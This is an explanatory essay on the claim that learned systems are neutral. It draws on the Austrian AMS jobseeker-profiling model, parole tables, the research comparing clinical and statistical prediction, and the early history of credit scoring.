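# The Claim That Learned Systems Are Neutral, and How It Has Shaped Their Use

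## What the neutrality argument claims

The neutrality argument is that a learned system is more objective than a person or a hand-written rule, and so deserves more trust. Here, a learned system is one whose weights or behaviour someone has fitted to data, such as a points-based credit score or a large language model. A hand-written rule is one whose factors and weights a person chose directly. Researchers, lenders, employers and public officials have made the argument for about a century, in favour of parole tables, credit scores, hiring software, courtroom risk scores and language models. It remains common. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, lists neutrality and objectivity among the narratives that shape how societies take up artificial intelligence.

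Austria's public employment service, the AMS, made the claim unusually plainly. In October 2018 it announced a statistical model that would sort jobseekers into three groups. Group A was for people with a better than 66% chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months. Group C was for people with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years, and everybody else went into group B. The agency planned to concentrate training on group B because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the others. In reply to questions from the country's Ombud for Equal Treatment, the agency said it aimed for "the highest objectivity possible", meaning that the score followed "the real chances on the labor market". *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) traces these statements through the agency's letters, the developer's documentation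 and the reports of oversight bodies. It also found that the system's defenders repeatedly pointed out that caseworkers had judged jobseekers' prospects more negatively than the software did.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People judge like cases differently, and their errors often lean against particular groups.
2. A hand-written rule is consistent, but its weights are its author's opinions.
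3. A learned system is consistent too, and its weights come from recorded outcomes.
4. A consistent procedure with weights from outcomes is more objective than one that rests on opinion.
5. The more objective procedure deserves more trust.

The neutrality argument's conclusion is that a learned system deserves more trust than either alternative. The complaint about people is that their judgements contain both noise, which is unwanted scatter between judgements of like cases, and bias, which is error that leans consistently one way. A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it removes that scatter. Whether it also has less bias depends on the data and on what people did with them. Most of the trouble with the argument comes from the word "objective", or "neutral", which people use for at least five different properties.

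### Five meanings of "neutral"

| Meaning | Human judgement | Hand-written rule | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rule for everyone | Rarely | Yes | Yes, while the model stays fixed |
| No protected trait among the inputs | Hard to arrange face to face | Yes, if the author omits the trait | Yes, if the builder omits the trait |
| Weights taken from data and not opinion | Only loosely, through experience | No | Yes, once people have chosen the data |
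| No intent to favour anyone | Sometimes | Depends on the author | The software has no intent; its builders may |
| No values beyond the stated aim | No | Seldom | Seldom |

Applying one rule to everybody is the easiest of these to achieve, but it guarantees less than it seems to. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, uses alphabetical order as an example. For the 2020/2021 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes by surname and then fell behind in hiring teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Surname initials are unevenly spread across ethnic groups. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

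The initial acted as a proxy, an input that carries information about a trait the rule does not mention. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which means burdening a protected group through a uniformly applied practice without sufficient justification. Under these definitions, the school boards treated nobody differently by race, and an argument about impact would depend on whether they had a good enough reason for using the alphabet.

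Removing the protected trait from a model's inputs prevents the most direct kind of disparate treatment but leaves the trait's proxies in place. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) reproduces a comparison of models with and without the protected trait on three large datasets. Leaving the trait out still lowered a statistical measure of disparate impact by 15 to 80%, and accuracy hardly fell.

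By contrast, an illustrative model in the Austrian agency's documentation deducted 0.14 for being female and counted care duties against women only. The head of the AMS defended the treatment of care duties by saying they had shown minimal effect on men's job prospects, and the agency said the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Whether the deduction harms women is less obvious than critics assumed, since it can move a woman out of group A and towards more help, or into group C and away from it. The two sides also meant different things by "neutral". The agency meant that the weights came from data, while its critics wanted a model that did not use sex. Where sex predicts employment, a model that takes every useful weight from the data will use sex, so it cannot be neutral in the critics' sense.

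A recent example of the argument that software is neutral because it has no intent to favour anyone comes from Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders "100% free of corruption", as The Express Tribune (2025) reported. Rama argued that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Software has no use for a bribe, but the people who commission it, build it and act on its output may. A year later the agency that developed Diella was itself under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Rama has also presented a centralised purchasing model in which technology supports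 every step and humans make the decisions, according to the government's own account in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. If people still make the decisions, the software's immunity protects only part of the process.

### Where people still choose

A learned system differs from a hand-written rule in that its weights come from data. Nobody at the AMS, or at Synthesis, the company that built its model, decided how many points to deduct for a health problem. A logistic regression produced those figures by fitting weights to past cases to predict a yes-or-no outcome. However, people also made a series of related decisions that no regression could make.

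One of them was the target, the recorded outcome that the model predicts. The AMS chose 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months and 180 days within two years. The developer's paper gave no reason for those periods, and the Austrian Ombudsman Board criticised the omission. The target is also a stand-in, because the model predicts who will find work, while an agency handing out training places wants to know whom training would help. A person with poor prospects gets the same score whether a course would help them a great deal or not at all.

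For its data, the agency reused jobseekers' social-security histories and their statements about themselves. Austrian law also allowed it to collect information on how employers recruit and hire, but it used none. Every input except one variable for the regional labour market therefore described the jobseeker, so an employer's prejudice could appear in the model only as a weakness of the applicant.

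How far back the training data goes also affects a model's predictions. Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict incomes in the four largest US states, giving one model the latest year of census data and the other the latest four years. The two were about equally accurate, so a modeller could not use accuracy to choose between them, yet around a tenth of their predictions differed by at least 10%. Höltgen and Williamson also cite earlier research on credit default, re-arrest and medical diagnosis, in which models with almost the same overall performance commonly disagreed about individuals by 20 to 40 percentage points.

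Höltgen and Williamson draw a stronger conclusion and apply it to the Austrian phrase about "real chances". They point out that a person's risk of lung cancer is usually the rate among similar people, and that this rate changes according to whether "similar" covers age, sex, country, smoking or diet. With enough attributes, the group shrinks to one person. On this view, there is no true individual probability for the data to reveal. They accept that a model can predict well on average, but their argument removes the defence that a modeller's choices hardly matter because, with enough data, every choice leads to the same true risk.

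The AMS made other choices about inputs besides whether to include sex. It left out soft skills because it considered them too hard to measure, yet it reduced a person's health to a yes-or-no variable. The choice of model type also favours some priorities over others. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that the rise of deep learning, which uses large neural networks, went together with a habit of testing models where data and computing power are plentiful. They argue that this habit favours the centralisation of power and works against privacy and the environment.

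Finally, people decide how to use the output. The first technical paper on the Austrian system did not discuss how caseworkers would use it. After outside inquiries, the developer described the score for the first time as a "second opinion" that a caseworker could correct. That description later mattered in court. The data protection authority had banned the system in August 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court found it lawful on 1 September 2025 because advisers kept full authority to override it, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). By then the agency had had to delete the system's data, and The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* describes the project as permanently dead.

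Some engineers would reduce this list to one item, the data. In 2020, after an image-sharpening program turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." Stinson offers the Toronto classrooms as a counterexample. The list of surnames had no errors to correct, and the fault lay in using its order, harmless in itself, to ration something scarce.

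An older classification covers such cases. In their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used "bias" to mean systematic unfair discrimination and sorted it by origin. Preexisting bias exists in society or in the designers before the system is built. Technical bias comes from limits and shortcuts in the design, such as forcing an ambiguous concept into a formula. Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or the state of knowledge no longer match what the designers expected. The types overlap, and Stinson finds that all three describe Street Bump about equally well. This phone app, which reported potholes to a city's repair system, favoured richer districts because more people there had smartphones.

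### The threshold

A prediction becomes a decision at a threshold, and here it is possible to show exactly what the data leave open. Suppose a judge has a score for a defendant awaiting trial: p, the probability that the defendant will commit a crime if released. Let Cd be the cost of a needless detention, and Cr the cost of a crime by someone released. Release has an expected cost of p × Cr. Detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cd, since it is needless only if the defendant would have committed no crime. Detention is the cheaper course when

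p × Cr > (1 − p) × Cd, which is the same as p > Cd / (Cd + Cr).

If a crime and a needless detention weigh the same, the cut-off for detention is 0.5. If a crime weighs four times as much, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A judge would release a defendant with a score of 0.3 under the first cut-off and detain them under the second, using the same model and data. Of every ten people who score 0.2, two would offend if released and eight would not, so a judge who detains them all accepts four needless detentions for each crime prevented. Arrest records can help to estimate the probability that a defendant will offend, but not to decide whether a crime should weigh four times as much as a needless detention.

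Some formulas set a cut-off without anyone choosing a ratio between the two kinds of error. According to the first Austrian technical paper, the developers maximised sensitivity plus specificity, which is the share of people who found work whom the model had predicted correctly, plus the same share for those who did not. This formula still implies a ratio, because when the probabilities are accurate it puts the cut-off at the overall rate of the outcome. If a fifth of defendants would offend, the cut-off is 0.2, and the formula treats one crime as being as bad as four needless detentions only because offenders make up a fifth of the pool. The AMS later gave a different account, in which it had set the cut-offs so that mistakes would fall mostly in group B, where people keep their support, a humane preference that did not come from the data.

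The calculation also assumes that p is accurate for everyone. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same outcome rate whatever their group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly flags. A calibrated score can still have different false positive rates for different groups. This conflict was central to the later dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts.

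Agencies also choose which measure to publish. The first Austrian paper gave only precision, the share of people placed in a group who turned out to belong there, which was 80 to 84% for group A. Allhutter and colleagues show how little precision alone reveals. If 30 of 100 jobseekers belong in group A, one model might place 30 people there and be right about 24, while another places 10 and is right about 8. Both have a precision of 80%, but the first misses 6 people who belong in group A and the second misses 22. Their false positive rates also differ, at about 9% and 3%.

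Philosophers of science met the threshold problem decades earlier. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Declaring a drug free of poison takes more evidence than declaring a batch of belt buckles sound. A builder of risk scores can reply that the software only reports a probability, p, and leaves the cut-off to the judge. That is a fair reply about the cut-off, but p already depends on the choices of target, data and inputs.

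### Whether any system can be free of outside values

The last of the five meanings is the most demanding. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) defines it precisely. A system is neutral only if values outside its aim have no influence on its results. A system's aim is what that kind of system is for, whatever its owner wants from it. A search engine is for finding relevant pages, even if the company behind it wants profit, so an engine that ranks its owner's shopping service above more relevant rivals is not neutral. A photocopier that will not copy banknotes is not neutral either.

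Phillips-Brown argues that search engines cannot meet this standard, and neither can most other consequential systems, because an aim usually has several dimensions and does not fix how to trade one against another. For example, someone searching for "hurricane" might find a long page that explains in detail how hurricanes form but describes an obscure storm, and a short page that is less informative but covers Hurricane Katrina, which people have heard of. Relevance alone does not settle which page should come first, yet the engine has to rank one above the other, so some other value decides the order.

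An objector can say that the searcher's purpose determines which answer is most relevant. A priest who asks why a man robbed banks wants to hear about his character, while a fellow robber wants to hear about the money. Phillips-Brown grants that some purposes determine how much weight each criterion gets, but denies that all do. A child who is curious about hurricanes has no particular aspect in mind, and her curiosity doesn't determine whether detail or fame matters more.

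Picking at random does not help, because someone has to decide what to randomise over. A newspaper that has room to interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, can give each candidate a one-in-six chance, which favours the Republicans as a party. Or it can give each party an even chance, which leaves each Democrat with a one-in-four chance and each Republican with one in eight.

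Systems with higher stakes have the same gap. "Qualified", for a hiring program, has as many dimensions as "relevant". A pre-trial score that combines the risk of a new crime with the risk of failing to appear in court needs an exchange rate between them. A program that labels foster children as at high risk of abuse needs a figure for "high", which could mean 10% or 50%. A designer could close the gap by writing the exchange rate into the aim, so that the system pursues exactly what is specified. The system might then count as neutral by Phillips-Brown's definition, which takes the aim as given. But a person would still have chosen the exchange rate, and anyone disadvantaged by it could ask why.

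Phillips-Brown does not think that failing the standard is a fault in itself. A search engine that withholds images of child abuse from people searching for them rightly puts another value ahead of relevance. The debate should be about which values play a part and how large a part.

### More neutral than what?

A defender of learned systems can accept all of this and still have a case, because the neutrality argument is comparative. It requires only that a system be more neutral than the person or rule it replaces, which was not perfectly neutral either.

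Phillips-Brown distinguishes between outside values that *supplement* an aim, by deciding between options the aim leaves open, and those that *override* it, by putting a worse option above a better one. Only overriding is avoidable. A manager who hires a less qualified nephew overrides the aim of finding qualified people. A program with no information about family ties cannot favor a nephew because he is family, even though somebody had to decide how much experience counts against exam results. A system can also have local neutrality, meaning that one particular kind of value, such as party politics, plays no role in its results. These are real gains, and critics need to say more than "no algorithm is neutral" to answer them.

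The neutrality argument has limits. A search engine with no political values in its design may still weight fame heavily, which lowers the ranking of a small party that struggles for attention. The party has a fair complaint, because a lighter weight on fame would have produced equally relevant results. A learned system can be more consistent than a caseworker, but a hand-written rule is just as consistent and often easier to read, so the system's advantage over a rule has to come from better weights. A mistaken weight also affects everyone the system scores, while one caseworker's prejudice affects only that caseworker's clients.

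Whether a system has better weights and less bias than a human judge has to be measured, and the Austrian comparison measured neither. Caseworkers were more pessimistic than the software, but that shows prejudice only if the software was right. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers may just have been more cautious about people at risk of long-term unemployment. To find out which forecasts were more accurate, one would have to record both for the same jobseekers and then check who found work.

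## Formulas against expert judgement, 1928 to 1979

Researchers have compared experts with formulas in this way since the 1920s. The formulas have usually done as well or better, and this record is the strongest evidence for the neutrality argument. American officials still describe this history as progress. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*, a US Justice Department guide, describes an evolution from an educated "guess" to "evidence-based prediction".

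### Burgess's parole table

In 1927 and 1928 three professors studied parole in Illinois at the request of the parole board's chairman. Until 1927 a supervisor and three assistants had decided the cases of the state's more than 7,000 prisoners, often after two or three minutes with the prisoner. The professors' report described prisoners as "guessed out of" prison. One of the professors, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, proposed using a statistical table instead. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) describes how the table worked.

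Burgess took the records of 3,000 paroled men, the last 1,000 paroled from each of three prisons by the end of 1924. For each of 21 factors, such as the offence, previous convictions, work record, marital status and neighbourhood, he sorted the men into categories and calculated how often those in each category had violated parole. He gave each man one point for every factor on which his category had a lower violation rate than average. Of the men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points.

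These rates overstate the method's accuracy, because Burgess tested the points on the same men whose records he had used to set them. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, an address to prison officials, Burgess (1936) said that later outcomes in a forthcoming study were close to the table's predictions.

Some of the categories contained opinions. Under "social type", the researchers sorted men into hobos, gangsters, drunkards, farm boys, recent immigrants and ne'er-do-wells, among others. They defined a ne'er-do-well partly as someone "never willing or able for any length of time to be law abiding", so whoever applied the label had already judged how the man would behave. Other factors were the nationality of the prisoner's father, a psychiatrist's prognosis, and whether the trial judge and prosecutor had recommended leniency.

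The categories' relation to parole violation also varied between prisons. At Pontiac, 36.8% of recent immigrants violated parole, compared with an average of 22.1%, but at Joliet only 4.0% did, compared with an average of 28.4%. A recent immigrant scored against the average for his own prison would have earned a point at Joliet and none at Pontiac.

Burgess's table was only partly a learned system. The data determined which categories earned a point, but the researchers chose the categories, and Burgess decided to weight every point equally.

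### Meehl's review and its successors

The psychologist Paul Meehl turned such comparisons into a general question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction clinical if an expert combined the information by judgement, and statistical if a fixed procedure combined it. The distinction concerns only the method of combining, so a formula can include an interviewer's impression if someone records it as a number or a category.

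Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that predicted outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the statistical method equalled or surpassed the experts in every study, after Grove and Meehl rescored one apparent exception as a tie.

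*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest later review, covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6 to 16%. Roughly half the studies were ties. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. The advantage is modest but consistent, and where experts are expensive, there is a case for using a formula even if it is only as accurate as they are.

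A study of Hodgkin's disease by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn suggests that experts can identify the relevant evidence but are poor at combining it. Doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival once Einhorn combined them in a regression.

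### A model of the judge

A formula normally gets its weights from recorded outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula built without them could improve on experts. He used judgements that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire with 11 scales. Hospitals had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic.

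For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a regression to find the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then rated the patients with those weights and compared the results with the diagnoses. In 25 of 29 cases, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of comparisons. But the average correlation with the diagnosis rose only from 0.28 to 0.31.

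Goldberg's explanation was that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days. A model applies the psychologist's usual weights every time. For repeated judgements of one case, the effect on squared error is easy to work out:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise² is the variance of the judgements around their own average. Suppose a patient will spend 30 days in hospital, and a doctor who reads the same file on four occasions forecasts 29, 41, 29 and 41 days. The average forecast is 35 days, so the bias is 5 days and its square is 25. Each forecast is 6 days from that average, so noise² is 36. The average squared error is 25 + 36 = 61. A model of the doctor that forecast 35 days every time would remove the noise but keep the bias, so its squared error would be 25.

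If the doctor overestimated only for patients from one district, and the model had the district among its inputs, the regression would give that district its own weight, and the model would add the extra days to the forecast for every patient from there. Goldberg quoted an earlier warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of judges who share a misconception will reproduce it. His own study could not have detected a uniform overestimate, because adding five days to every forecast does not change a correlation.

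A judge's departures from a formula may also contain insight, and Goldberg used an equation that allows for this:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

model's accuracy = G × Re

Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, which was 0.46. G is how closely predictions made with the judge's weights match that formula's predictions, on average 0.68. Rs is how closely the judge keeps to his or her own weights, on average 0.77. C is how closely the judge's departures from those weights match what the best formula misses, on average only 0.08.

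The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The judge applies the weights inconsistently, which reduces the figure to 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the last term adds back 0.05. So the psychologists did notice something that a linear formula missed, but they lost slightly more accuracy by being inconsistent than they gained by noticing it.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also reduced the noise. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, which was higher than the typical model's, and a model of that average did no better. A panel of experts can therefore achieve much of what a formula does, but every member has to judge every case, and averaging does not remove any bias they share.

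The weights in Goldberg's learned models summarised opinions, which complicates the argument that learned systems are neutral because their weights come from recorded outcomes.

### Equal and random weights

If a judge's weights are useful, they should predict better than weights picked at random. Dawes reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that random linear formulas predicted better than real judges, and set out the full comparison in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). For each data set, Dawes and a colleague put the inputs on a common scale and fixed the direction of each one in advance, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times. They also tried weighting every input equally.

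The table shows correlations with the outcome in the four data sets about people. The last column gives the accuracy of fitted weights on cases not used to fit them.

| Outcome and judges | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
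| Student grades, Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights were more accurate than the average judge in every row, and equal weights were more accurate still. Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three rows out of four.

This happens because formulas that use the same inputs, and weight each one in the same direction, tend to rank people similarly. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though they reverse the importance of the two inputs. Weights fitted to a small sample also partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes estimated that a regression might need 15 or 20 cases per input before it outperformed equal weights. The Illinois grades came from 90 students with ten inputs each, or nine cases per input.

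Very crude rules can work too. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and on average they classified about 74% of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified about 80% correctly. Dawes also reported that subtracting a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking predicted how happy they said they were. Harford (2026) retold this example in a newspaper column, *The surprising power of simple predictions*.

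This evidence helps the neutrality argument by supporting formulas over experts, but it also weakens the case for learned systems over hand-written rules. Someone who knows which inputs matter, and in which direction, can weight them equally and get much of the available accuracy from a rule that anyone can read and dispute. The exception is the psychiatric data, by far the largest of the four sets, where fitted weights reached 0.46 and equal weights only 0.34. Learning the weights can improve accuracy when there is plenty of data, but to show that it has, a developer needs to compare the system with a simple rule as well as with an unaided expert.

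### The experts' objections

Many clinicians objected that a formula can miss a rare but decisive fact. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which a formula predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

The usual reply is that experts find too many "broken legs", the exceptional facts that would justify overriding a formula. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included interviews, where they would be expected to spot such facts. Dawes added that exceptions disadvantage other people. An admissions officer who accepts a student with a low score because of a special talent turns away someone with a higher score, whose own talents may have gone unchecked.

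These replies are weaker when an expert knows something that the formula does not. Goldberg's psychologists had only the test scores, so they could not have learned of something like a broken leg. His results show that experts combine the same information less well than a formula does, but not whether an expert with extra information should sometimes overrule the formula.

Critics also said that the comparisons were unfair because researchers had chosen poor judges, or had obscured the best ones by averaging. Dawes answered that only five of Goldberg's 29 psychologists did better than equal weights, and none did better than the fitted formula. He said that critics had not produced superior experts in 25 years. But in one of his own comparisons, the admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 came from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had kept changing its rating scale.

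Results could also depend on how researchers prepared the data. Libby found that 77% of his loan officers did better than models of their own judgements. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models did better than the officers.

William Remus and Lawrence Jenicke objected in 1978 that a correlation does not reflect that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that a graduate school with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants. That is a good answer for admissions, but a parole board has no fixed number of places, so it still has to choose a threshold.

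Finally, the formulas were not very accurate. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later ratings, against 0.2 for the committee's. One dean told Dawes that this was no real improvement, since "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes pointed out that the formula explained 16% of the variation in the ratings, against 4% for the committee. He thought people expected more only because they wanted the future to be predictable.

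### Why Illinois wanted a number

Accuracy does not explain which institutions adopted formulas. Illinois began using Burgess's method in 1933, two decades before Meehl's review. In 1979, with far better evidence available, Dawes knew of only four universities that used a linear formula to select applicants, and only for a first screening.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that secure professions prefer to rely on their members' expertise, and that officials turn to numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. An official who follows a rule can say that anybody else would have reached the same result. Porter calls the practice of following explicit rules that leave little room for personal judgement "mechanical objectivity". One of his examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost–benefit analysis for dams and other water projects while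 powerful opponents were challenging its decisions.

The Illinois parole board was in a similar position. The 1928 study had found signs in many prisoners' files that lawyers or politicians were working to get them released. In his 1936 address, Burgess described a hostile public and newspapers that reported parolees' crimes but never their successes, and ran editorials such as "Abolish the Parole Board?" He said the only answer he knew to the dramatic case was "the appeal to statistics".

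At one prison, parole violations were 40% below the number the table predicted, or 18.8% below after allowing for the board's choice of lower-risk men. But Burgess also credited better supervision, so the figures do not show how much the table contributed. The board still made the decisions, interviewing each prisoner and considering public feeling about the case, and Burgess warned against using the table "too mechanically".

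In *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, Harcourt (2015) accepts that risk tools "protect political actors" who want to justify releasing prisoners, but thinks the harm to racial justice outweighs this benefit. In his earlier history, he showed that parole formulas gradually dropped social background and concentrated on criminal history. The federal parole score of the 1970s had seven inputs, most of them about past offending. An early California score had four, including race. Even without race as an input, criminal history would act as a proxy for it, because a criminal record partly reflects whom the police chose to stop and arrest. The same objection applies to modern court risk scores.

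In *History, Race, and Prediction*, a review of Harcourt's later book on the subject, Gross (2008) goes further and argues that prediction in criminal law has always involved racial profiling. Burgess's table gives that view some support because it included the father's nationality. But parole boards were not necessarily fairer when they relied on their own judgement, which could be prejudiced in ways that left no record.

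### The outcomes behind the scores

All these comparisons took an outcome as given and measured how well people and formulas predicted it. Burgess used parole violation, which depends partly on what the parole rules forbid and how closely officers watch. Goldberg used a hospital diagnosis, which is itself a clinician's judgement. Dawes used grades and faculty ratings, although he said a graduate school would really like to predict something like "professional self-actualization". That had no precise definition, and nobody could have measured it until at least 20 years after the students finished their doctorates.

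Dawes also described a case in which people had to choose the aims openly. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The aims were to stop a person from shooting back, to avoid serious injury and to avoid harm to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman also asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each aim.

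The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping people and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. However, the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical, so equal weights counted the danger of injury about twice as heavily as stopping power. No ballistics test could have shown whether that was the right balance.

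## Credit scoring and the law that recognised it, 1941 to 2007

Lenders adopted formulas more widely than universities did. In 1979, when Dawes could name only four universities that selected applicants by formula, lenders used credit scores in 20 to 30% of their decisions. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat 2019) takes that estimate from congressional testimony by Bill Fair, president of the scoring company Fair Isaac. Scores were cheap and quick, and from the mid-1970s federal law gave lenders another reason to use them.

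### From the credit manager to the scorecard

Before scoring, credit managers interviewed applicants about their money and private lives, and noted how they dressed and behaved. In the 1930s the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel and a few other lenders began awarding points for occupation, income, marital status, race and neighbourhood, and gave credit to anyone whose total passed a set mark. The lenders wrote these rules by hand and chose some of the factors because they thought those factors revealed moral fibre.

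Historians usually treat David Durand's *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing* (1941) as the first statistical study of who repays loans. Durand, a doctoral student working for the National Bureau of Economic Research, studied which loans had gone bad, using records of about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders, with roughly equal numbers of good and bad ones. In a survey about what lenders should look for, 126 bankers stressed character, past payments and steady work, and almost none mentioned the applicant's sex. But the loan records showed that women were better risks than men, which surprised several credit executives.

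Durand found that income was almost no help in predicting who would repay a cash loan. He attributed this partly to lenders having already turned away people with very low incomes, so the records could not show whether those people would have repaid. The result meant that lenders had little to gain by giving income more weight, but not that they could safely give it less. Any scorecard built only from approved loans has the same problem.

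Durand also combined the factors into formulas using discriminant analysis, which finds the weights that best separate two groups. He doubted that lenders could use the formulas, because they left out character and past payments, were based on loans that lenders had already screened, and made sense only to trained mathematicians. The industry largely ignored the work. When Fair Isaac offered scoring to 50 lenders in the late 1950s, only the American Investment Company replied. Fair Isaac analysed that company's successes and failures and turned the results into a card that the lender's staff could use without any statistics.

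### A three-factor example

To build a scorecard, a developer sorts past loans into good and bad, then counts how often each answer on the application form appears in each group. The job tenure figures in the table below come from samples of 100 good and 100 bad loans that Durand obtained from a New England bank. The other figures are invented.

| Answer on the form | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans | Good ÷ bad | Points |
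|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more in job | 45.5% | 22.0% | 2.07 | +10 |
| Under ten years in job | 54.5% | 78.0% | 0.70 | −5 |
| Owns home | 50% | 25% | 2.00 | +10 |
| Does not own home | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | −6 |
| Has bank account | 60% | 40% | 1.50 | +6 |
| No bank account | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | −6 |

The points are ten times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so each additional ten points doubles the odds that a loan will be good. Suppose 2% of the bank's loans go bad, which is odds of 49 to 1 in favour of a good loan. An applicant with a short job tenure, no home and no bank account scores −17, which lowers the odds to 49 × 0.70 × 0.67 × 0.67, or about 15 to 1.

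If a good loan earns the bank $50 and a bad one loses $1,000, the bank breaks even when the odds of repayment are 20 to 1, and it should refuse an applicant whose odds are between 10 and 20 to 1. If it can charge enough to earn $100 on each good loan, it breaks even at 10 to 1 and should accept the same applicant. The lender estimates the odds from its records, but it sets the threshold according to prices and how much business it wants.

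Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three answers are unrelated among good borrowers and among bad ones. But homeowners have often been in their jobs for a long time, so multiplying would count that stability twice. Developers therefore fit all the weights together, by discriminant analysis or regression.

They also have to decide what "bad" means. Durand wrote that, in theory, a bad loan is one that loses money, but lenders could not say exactly when a loan stopped being profitable. They used rough signs such as court action or repossession instead, so the target was already a stand-in for what they cared about.

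Each early scorecard applied to only one lender. Poon (2012) points out in *What Lenders See*, a history of Fair Isaac's scorecard, that repayment depended on the lender as well as the borrower, since a polite phone call and a stern letter could produce different results. A vice-president of a Dallas bank told Congress he was amazed that a scorecard designed for the bank's credit cards could not separate good accounts from bad in another of its loan products.

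### The argument in Congress

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from considering an applicant's sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. Some lenders had used these traits openly. Kiviat cites a points system from a period lasting into the early 1970s. It gave applicants seven points for being white, four for being Hispanic and none for being Black.

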